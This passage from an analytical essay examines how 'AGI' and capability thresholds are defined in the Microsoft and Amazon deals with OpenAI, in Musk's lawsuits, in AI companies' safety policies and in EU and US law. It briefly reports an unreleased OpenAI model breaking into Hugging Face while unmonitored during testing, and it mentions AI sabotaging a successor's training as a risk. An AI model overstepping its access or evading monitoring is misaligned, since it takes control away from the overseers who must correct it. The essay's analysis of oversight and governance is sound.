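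Triggers such as wind speed are much better than AGI, but they would be hard to copy. Wind speed works because it is closely related to the damage that investors care about. A contract with a fixed test of general AI, like those on Metaculus, would be easier to apply, but it might still shift billions of dollars because of how a system performs on an old video game.

OpenAI and Microsoft stopped making OpenAI's payments to Microsoft depend on AGI. Under the terms they announced on April 27, 2026 (Microsoft, 2026), OpenAI pays the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its license through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison and others inferred from the quoted phrase that the AGI clause was gone, which seems right, although the amended contract isn't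 public.

OpenAI gave up the chance to end its payments early by reaching AGI, and Microsoft gave up the chance to collect for longer if AGI came late. In return, OpenAI got a cap on its total payments and could sell through any cloud provider. Microsoft no longer had to pay OpenAI a share of its own sales of OpenAI's models. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* puts that share at 20%. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes the saving as what Microsoft got for giving up exclusivity.

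Cloud computing seems to have been the immediate reason for the new deal. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI wanted to offer products on Amazon's cloud and that Microsoft thought this might break their contract. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, likewise treats the change mainly as official approval for deals OpenAI was already making. There is no public evidence that the companies dropped the clause because they couldn't agree on what AGI was, though under the new terms they no longer need to agree.

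When Brockman spoke of an "AGI era" in September, his words had no known effect on what OpenAI owed Microsoft. The April terms had only recently replaced those of October 2025, under which people would have asked at once whether he was declaring AGI, and OpenAI would have had a large financial reason to say yes. The April terms make his remark easier to take at face value, although a company that hopes to sell shares to the public can still benefit from such a claim.

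### Amazon's $35 billion

*Amazon's $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* (Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes, February 2026) reported that part of the money could depend on OpenAI reaching AGI or going public. According to Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026), the report put the amounts at $15 billion upfront and $35 billion if OpenAI met either condition. The companies were still negotiating then.

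GeekWire then examined the filings on the final deal. Amazon can invest the remaining $35 billion whenever it likes, but a public offering of OpenAI's shares or a "Mandatory Funding Event" can force it to invest. After a Mandatory Funding Event, Amazon has five business days to buy the remaining shares. The definition of that event is hidden in the public version of the filing.

The filings don't show whether the undisclosed milestone for Amazon's payment is AGI. GeekWire took Altman's comment to CNBC that "we’re not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached" as a sign that it isn't. But the comment could be true even if the milestone is AGI, because Amazon's payment would start at the milestone, whereas Microsoft's rights were set to stop at AGI.

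If the event that triggers Amazon's obligation is AGI, OpenAI gains from an early date, as it did under the Microsoft clause. The timing would matter even more than it did with Microsoft, because Amazon's obligation expires on December 31, 2028. Under a strict definition, the trigger might never take effect, while a loose one could bring OpenAI $35 billion within a week. Both companies have waived a jury trial, so a judge would probably settle any dispute that reached court.

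### Musk's lawsuits

Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later left, came closest to getting a court to define AGI. In his first complaint, filed in February 2024, he asked a California state court to rule that GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's license. He withdrew the case a few months later, before any judge had ruled on the question.

Musk's later federal case, which went to trial in April 2026, relied much less on the definition of AGI. He argued that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission by becoming a business. That mission, set out in OpenAI's 2015 founding documents, was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Musk also testified that early plans for a for-profit arm would have limited its profits and ended it once AGI was "figured out".

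In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) described AGI as "artificial intelligence with the ability to outperform humans". This is much looser than the charter's definition because it doesn't mention autonomy, work or how many tasks a system must do. Read literally, it would include a chess engine. The phrase appeared only in a summary of OpenAI's mission, and the case didn't depend on it, but it shows how easily the definition changes even in a legal document.

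The jury reached its verdict in two hours. It found that Musk had sued too late under a three-year limit and didn't rule on whether OpenAI had broken its promises, Fortune (2026) reported. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors also found for Microsoft because of the time limit. The case therefore depended on when Musk should have known about OpenAI's changes, and the court never had to decide what AGI was.

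## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies

The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't depend on the term AGI, although OpenAI built its deal with Microsoft around it. The policies consist of what *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) called “conditional, or if-then, commitments”. If a model reaches a capability named in the policy, the company must have the corresponding safeguards in place. For example, if a model can significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic's policy calls for filters that block dangerous requests and for security against theft of the model.

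These commitments are voluntary, unlike the legal thresholds in the next section. Each company writes its own thresholds, decides whether its models have crossed them, and can revise the policy.

### Specific capabilities instead of AGI

A company couldn't use a threshold for AGI to decide which safeguards it needs. Filters that stop a model from explaining how to make nerve gas don't stop an AI research assistant from sabotaging the training of its successor. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, sorted whole models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In October 2024 the company switched to thresholds for specific capabilities so that it could target its safeguards, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

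The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder, OpenAI counts a capability as a risk only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. It would be hard to show that AGI is measurable, and harder to show that it meets the other criteria.

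GPT-6 Astra shows the advantage of this approach. On August 7, 2026, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have reached the framework's top level, Critical, for cybersecurity, and OpenAI moved work on the model into more secure research environments. OpenAI confirmed the rating, which required stronger safeguards, on September 1 in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Two days after the rating was confirmed, Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, but none of the safeguards depended on whether Astra counted as AGI.

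The trigger had a narrow effect, though. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the week after August 7, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. A threshold that applies to one model can redirect a company's research without slowing it much.

Automated AI research is the hardest capability to define in this way. Companies watch for it because AI that improves AI could quickly bring every other threshold closer. But a definition has to compare AI with human researchers, so it must specify which humans, which tasks and what cost, as discussed in the first section.

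### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

A revision can clarify a threshold by ruling out a misreading, raise or lower the capability needed to cross it, or change what happens when AI crosses it. Anthropic has made all three kinds of revision since 2023.

| Version | What AI had to do | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | replicate and adapt on its own; no threshold for AI research | |
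| 2.0, October 2024 | “significantly advance AI development” | new threshold; replication alone no longer triggers stronger safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | automate entry-level AI research, or dramatically accelerate AI scaling | clarified: two separate levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | same | triggers less: ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | “compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year” | moved, and triggers less |
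| 3.1, April 2026 | double the pace of progress in AI capabilities | clarified: not researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or double the actual pace of progress | clarified again |

Versions 3.2 and 3.3 left this threshold alone, and Anthropic still listed 3.4 as the current version on December 2, 2026.

By February 2026, Anthropic was struggling to apply AI R&D-4, the lower of the two thresholds from version 2.1. Most of the automated tests had become too easy for its models, so the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety document released with the model, relied mainly on a staff survey. None of the 16 respondents thought that three months of better tooling could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold, but admitted that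 ruling this out was “becoming increasingly difficult” and required “assessments that are more subjective than we would like”.

A survey of 16 people is weak evidence. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random, a result of zero would be compatible with about 17% of its staff believing the opposite (0.83¹⁶ is about 5%). They were also judging their own employer's product, and each had to decide what an entry-level researcher does, much as Müller and Bostrom's respondents had to imagine a "typical human". Despite the result, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

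Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the reference to an entry-level researcher. The new threshold, compressing two years of progress into one, is much higher. A company could hand all its junior research to AI and still fall well short of it, because progress also depends on senior researchers' judgment and on computing power for experiments.

Readers noticed that the new phrase could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 specifies the pace of progress, and the two meanings differ greatly. Anthropic's example assumes that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. At twice that pace, they would make two years of progress in one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

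Now suppose computing power still triples each year. If doubling researchers' productivity doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, algorithms improve 9-fold in a year and the combined gain is 27-fold, which is only one and a half normal years of progress. A combined gain of 81-fold would require a 27-fold improvement in algorithms, or three normal years of algorithmic progress. Researchers would probably need to be more than three times as productive to achieve this, since they also have to wait for experiments to finish.

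The interpretation of the threshold may have determined whether Anthropic had crossed it. If the threshold had meant doubled productivity, and Anthropic had believed its staff's estimate of a fourfold gain, the company would already have crossed it easily.

Version 3.4 dealt with another ambiguity. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its old pace because the easy discoveries had run out, but AI tools keep it at the old pace. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. Under the current text, this doesn't meet the threshold. Anthropic argued that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. It conceded that the threshold “has proven difficult to operationalize”.

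### A threshold that no model had met

METR then checked Anthropic's judgment, with access to a private version of the company's August 2026 risk report, which covered Anthropic's models as of July 15. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought it “plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time”. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

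Five days later, in an amended prospectus for its planned share sale, Anthropic declared the threshold met. According to the filing, as quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based this on “what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress”, not on current models. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the prospectus, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, “though this assessment is uncertain”.

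The two statements are consistent, because the current wording counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. But some of the policy's duties apply only to a “highly capable” model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. If the company has crossed it and no model has, it's unclear when those duties begin:

- Anthropic must get an outside review of any risk report that covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information.
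- It must delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.
- If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic must match them, and delay until it does.

The second duty covers models that are about to exist. But OpenAI was also reporting rapid progress on automated research, so Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that it was alone.

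The policy also lists measures that Anthropic plans to take at this threshold, such as logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for problems. Anthropic had at least one of these measures ready early. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, on October 6 it met its goal of building an automated system at least as good as its outside bug hunters at getting past its biological weapons filters.

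None of this requires a pause. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, and that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, had criticized the company for racing toward AI that can build itself. Anthropic has at least acknowledged that research speed needs its own rules, and in October it promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

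### The matching thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of that would be several months of progress at a pace that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

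| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces researchers | all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | a superhuman AI research scientist | any Google team that works on improving AI algorithms, at similar cost |
| AI speeds up progress | twice as fast, observed or expected | five times as fast for several months | substantially faster than in the past |

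Google DeepMind set its two conditions as separate levels in its Frontier Safety Framework. The first, replacing *any* one team, is probably easier to meet than replacing a whole research staff. The second uses the word "substantially", which leaves it almost entirely to the company's judgment.

The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's Critical level would take effect too late, after about three years' worth of progress. The three-year figure is right if "several months" means about seven, because seven months at a fivefold pace would bring 35 months of progress. At Anthropic's twofold pace, seven months would bring 14 months of progress, and Anthropic can act on an expected doubling without waiting. The essay also points out that OpenAI never defined a "generational" improvement, and that self-improvement was the only tracked category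 in the GPT-5.5 system card that no outsider had evaluated.

One proposal is for OpenAI to halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, as judged by an independent body. This threshold would be much clearer, but to measure it METR would need tasks that take people months, and in early 2026 it was already short of tasks that take half a day.

OpenAI has also changed what its thresholds trigger. Its first framework, from December 2023, ruled out releasing any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that, after the April 2025 revision, OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI described the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, with clearer guidance. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the revision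 downgraded or dropped key risk areas and that OpenAI's list of changes was incomplete. Another review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that OpenAI hadn't yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

That gap mattered when Astra came close. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fit the systems the company was building. By then one of its unreleased models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody was monitoring the model because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. An if-then commitment can't help if the company misjudges whether its condition has been met. In late September OpenAI was still working on a framework that would require structured safety documentation for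 training runs, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

It's also unclear how many people OpenAI devotes to these judgments. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### OpenAI's automated research intern

Apart from its safety thresholds, OpenAI has public goals for automating research. In October 2025 Altman announced that the company aimed to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a “legitimate AI researcher”, able to handle whole projects, by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). On September 6, 2026, OpenAI said it had met the first goal “according to our measurements”. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research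 tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The published evidence covers shorter tasks. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and left out cases with an uncertain outcome. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This doesn't refute the claim, since interns also need help, but it shows how much the claim depends on the phrase "under human direction".

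OpenAI published success rates without any human help in November, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported:

| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| monitoring training runs | | 79% |
| writing code that serves models to users | | 25% |

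In October, doubling a task's length cut the success rate by about a quarter. If that pattern continued, agents would complete roughly 20% of three-day tasks alone. This is a crude extrapolation from two data points, and success with human help would be higher. But OpenAI's definition doesn't specify a success rate, so 20% could meet its "can carry out" standard or fall far short of it.

The kind of work matters just as much. A lab could truthfully describe its agents as excellent or poor research interns, depending on whether it gave them training runs to watch or serving code to write. The average success rate also depends on which tasks researchers delegate. It can rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers learn what agents are good at, and it can fall even as the agents get better if researchers start delegating harder work.

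OpenAI also reported that its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that runs all night and fails counts as much as one that succeeds.

Only OpenAI can currently check the intern claim, because the tasks, logs and classifier are all internal. The company deserves credit for publishing unflattering figures, and it acknowledges that its methods are preliminary. Sarma and colleagues think laboratories are best placed to measure how far AI automates their research, and that outsiders' inferences would be far less reliable. They recommend standard formats that companies could share. METR's review of Anthropic suggests a practical compromise, in which the company collects the data and outsiders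 with access to it make their own judgment.

Goals and safety thresholds also create different incentives. OpenAI gained favorable publicity by declaring the intern goal met, and the declaration imposed no duties. Declaring a safety threshold crossed can mean extra costs and delays. A company may therefore define "automated research" loosely for its goals and strictly for its safety policy, even when it applies both definitions to the same system.

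### Do the revisions follow the evidence?

Anthropic's explanation for its revisions is that the early thresholds were hard to apply. It found them “far more ambiguous” than it had expected, as AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* quotes. OpenAI likewise points out that it wrote its framework well before models had the capabilities it now has to judge. Critics suspect that companies change the rules when a model is about to break them. The dates fit that suspicion quite well:

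| Revision | What was happening |
|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2, May 14, 2025 | eight days later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, for Claude Opus 4 |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 24, 2026 | two weeks earlier, Anthropic had found it hard to rule out AI R&D-4 |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 8, 2026 | a week later, it had models that METR thinks may have crossed the threshold |
| OpenAI's planned rewrite, August 18, 2026 | 11 days earlier, Astra had shown signs of Critical cyber capability |

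But timing alone can't show which explanation is right, because the companies' explanation predicts the same timing. Nobody has to decide what "entry-level researcher" means until a model can do some of that researcher's work, so ambiguities come to light just as the threshold gets close.

The direction of the changes is more informative, because if Anthropic had only been fixing poor wording, some changes should have made the threshold easier to cross and others harder. The 2026 changes to the automated research threshold mostly made it harder. The rewrite raised it from entry-level research to a doubling of progress, version 3.1 ruled out the easier reading of "doubling", and version 3.4 excluded cases in which AI merely offsets a slowdown. Each change has a sensible rationale, and three are too few to prove a bias, but they support the critics' view.

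However, Anthropic itself added the threshold, and four months after the last revision it announced that it had crossed the threshold. A company determined never to cross it could have waited for a current model to meet the test. But the announcement had milder consequences for Anthropic than it would have had under the old policy, and a prospectus has to warn investors about known risks.

The biggest change was to what a threshold triggers, and poor wording doesn't explain it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described itself as “a public commitment not to train or deploy” models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Since February 2026 Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations unless its competitors do. Its reason is that if careful developers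 paused and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace.

That may be correct, but Anthropic also had competitors in 2023 and could have made the same argument then. By the time it did, keeping the promise would probably have hurt the company more. In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. Readers learn more about its models than before, but crossing a threshold restricts the company less.

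Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties, rather than the companies themselves, decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether that case is good enough. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown (Kahn, 2026, in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

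## Definitions and compute thresholds in law

Most laws on advanced AI, like company safety policies, avoid the term AGI. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States instead regulate models that can do many kinds of tasks and took an enormous number of calculations to train. A few official texts name AGI or superintelligence, but they mostly give advice or order studies.

### The EU's general-purpose models

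The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates general-purpose AI models. Its definition, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers a model that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". It doesn't compare the model with humans. The definition is close to the standard Agüera y Arcas and Norvig used when they called the language models of 2023 AGI, so the Act treats what two prominent researchers considered the goal of the field as an ordinary product. It excludes models that developers use for research or prototyping before putting them on the market.

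"Significant" and "competently" are vague, so in July 2025 the European Commission, which enforces these rules, issued guidelines with a numerical threshold. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A model that does only one narrow task doesn't count, however much computing it used. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) points out that compressed or distilled versions of a model inherit its operation count. Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a large one, which takes far less computing than training the large one.

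Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model can enter this group in two ways:

- It has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission but can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides.
- The Commission designates it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, because its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria include benchmark results and the number of users.

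The European Commission says the group is meant to contain the most advanced models "at that point in time", so its membership may change. The Commission can amend the 10²⁵ figure but hasn't so far. The text on ai-act-law.eu lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to amend it.

### California and New York

American lawmakers mostly use a figure ten times higher. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces it to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but states kept the number. (CSIS defines the unit as operations *per second*, which measures a computer's speed. The laws count the total.)

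California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act now define their targets in much the same way:

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Covered model | general model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | the same |
| Developers with extra duties | annual revenue over $500 million | the same |
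| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | depends on severity | 72 hours |

New York's original bill, which the legislature passed in June 2025, also required the computing for a model to have cost over $100 million, and it covered some cheaper models distilled from larger ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the 10²⁶ figure as common to the recent state laws. Illinois has since become the third state with such a law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

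In these states, the operation count only determines which developers have duties. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, but the company chooses the capability thresholds in that framework. Anthropic, for example, still decides what "automated research" means in its own policy.

### Why the same number comes to mean something else

A compute threshold is easy to apply. The EU Act defines an operation precisely, and developers plan large training runs well ahead, so they should know before they finish that a model will cross the line, as Pinsent Masons explains. Nobody has to decide what a typical human can do. But lawmakers care about the count only as a sign of capability, and that link weakens for several reasons:

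1. Researchers find better algorithms, so a given capability takes fewer operations each year.
2. Developers distill large models into small ones. Unless the law adds the large model's operations, as the EU guidelines do, the small one can fall under the line.
3. Developers use more computing after the original training run. Some of it goes into fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which California's law counts. The rest goes into letting the finished model reason for longer, which none of these laws counts.

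The computing a model uses while answering can greatly affect its performance. In ARC Prize's standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's best score was more than three times its score at the low reasoning setting, with the same amount of training compute.

The effect of better algorithms is easier to calculate. Anthropic's safety policy assumes that in a normal year developers make their algorithms three times as efficient. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) had found nearly the same rate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, with the computing needed for a given performance halving about every eight months. At a threefold annual gain, a training run at the 10²⁶ line produces a much more capable model each time a lawmaker reuses the number:

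| Text | Date | Threshold | Operations needed for an equally capable model in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, a Senate bill | December 2024 | 10²⁶ | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| SB 53 | September 2025 | 10²⁶ | 8 × 10²⁶ |
| FRONTIER Act, a House bill | July 2026 | 10²⁶ | 20 × 10²⁶ |

A model that needed 10²⁶ operations to train in October 2023 would have needed only about 5 × 10²⁴ by July 2026, too few to meet even the EU's lower presumption. In terms of capability, the unchanged legal threshold therefore rose about 20-fold in under three years. That factor is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given capability halves every 5 to 14 months, which puts the increase anywhere from 5-fold to about 90-fold. The increase may also have sped up recently, if METR is right that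 Anthropic has been progressing at about twice its historical rate.

Within months of the Act coming into force, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model trained with less compute than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The company reported that the model, DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, achieved results comparable to those of leading American models. According to its technical report, it uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Using the common approximation of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold.

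Growing budgets cause the opposite problem. A company whose largest training run uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and whose compute triples every year, will cross 10²⁶ in about a year and a half, even if the leading companies are far ahead by then. The threshold should therefore rise over time if a law is meant to cover only the most advanced models, but fall if it is meant to cover every model above some level of danger. The word "frontier" suggests the first aim, but the harms these laws describe, such as help with biological weapons, suggest the second.

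### Official texts that name AGI

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress. The first recommendation in its 2024 annual report was that Congress fund a program like the Manhattan Project to race to an AGI capability. The report defines AGI as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". These are different standards, since a system that equals the best mathematicians meets the first in mathematics but not the second. The report doesn't specify who would judge whether the program had succeeded, and an agency would need someone to do that before it could decide when to stop paying for the program.

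The defense authorization act for 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, mentions AGI. It requires the Defense Department to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, which is to study technologies that could lead to AGI, what adversaries are doing and how the department should prepare. Nothing in that mandate starts or stops when AGI arrives, so the committee can work with a loose definition and could even study several at once.

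The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines "superintelligence" as AI that can work autonomously for long periods in open-ended settings, match or exceed humans in most domains, and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control. Without the last condition, this would be a fairly ordinary definition of AGI. In one respect, the bill's definition is easier to meet than the Commission's definition of AGI, which requires surpassing the best humans at everything. A reader who assumes that superintelligence always comes after AGI would therefore put these two definitions in the wrong order.

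The senators based developers' duties on training compute rather than on that definition. Developers would have to submit any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to a federal testing program and hand over code, training data and the model itself on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Energy Department would run the tests and advise Congress on how close AI was to superintelligence, and Congress would decide how to respond. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were pressing for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026.

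### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Congress hasn't passed a general law on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none relies on a finding that AGI exists.

The fullest public definitions are in the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It starts with a "foundation model", which must have broad training data, be designed for general output and be adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model becomes a "frontier model" above 10²⁶ operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developer's finances then determine how many duties it has:

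| Developer | Revenue over 36 months | Spending on AI development over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | no minimum | no minimum |
| Large frontier | over $50 million | at least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier | over $5 billion | at least $10 billion |

Because a developer must meet both conditions, a laboratory that spent $10 billion on a superhuman system and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. It would have to publish a report on a frontier model before deploying it, but wouldn't need a safety framework or an annual audit.

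The operation count decides only whether a model is covered. To restrict a covered model, the Commerce Secretary would have to find in writing that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", which includes a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a procedure in which independent organizations licensed by the government would assess the largest developers and have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Secretary. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The procedure has a named decision-maker, a deadline and a route of appeal, all of which the AGI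 clause in OpenAI's early contract with Microsoft seems to have lacked.

Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's architects, released a summary of a revised version on November 19, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service), so the July definitions may change. In one major change, the revision leaves stronger state laws in place, whereas the July bill would have stopped states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting rules on frontier developers.

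Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The regulator would therefore have to make a decision, since a lack of objection would not count as approval.

The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, is still a discussion draft. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, and the Commerce Secretary could block models that failed government safety standards. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

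To enforce such a limit, officials would have to measure how fast capabilities were growing. Anthropic tried to define a doubling of that rate and had to revise its definition several times to make the meaning clear. The draft also allows limits on the inputs to development, such as computing power, which would be easier to enforce. But these limits would become outdated, as compute thresholds do, because a company with a fixed supply of computing power can still improve its algorithms.

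### A testing framework with an undisclosed scope

The US government already influences which models companies release, though no statute defines those models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

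In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a model falls within it because of its training computation, its test results or an official's judgment. In practice the administration decides which models are covered. Secrecy has some justification if the criteria would reveal what a model can do in a cyberattack, but a developer can't plan around a threshold it doesn't know. If officials tightened the threshold between two releases, outsiders couldn't tell whether the standard had changed or the second model was more dangerous.

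### One Chinese term for two ideas

The standard Chinese translation of AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). *Tongyong* means "general" in the sense of "for general use", so the phrase can equally mean "general-purpose AI", a term the EU AI Act defines by a much lower standard.

In April 2023 the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's top policy body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can be translated as "AGI" or "general-purpose AI". The first translation makes this sound like a national decision to build a machine that matches human minds, while the second makes it sound like support for an industry that ChatGPT had just made famous. The statement was too short to show which was meant. A month later Beijing's city government used the same term in the title of measures on computing power, training data and large language models, which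 suggests that officials there meant general-purpose models. But they may not have distinguished between the two if they saw existing models as the first step toward AGI.

The translation affects American policy because the case for a Manhattan Project depends partly on whether China is racing for the same thing. A single sentence from the Politburo is weak evidence that it is, at least until other documents show which meaning the Politburo intended.

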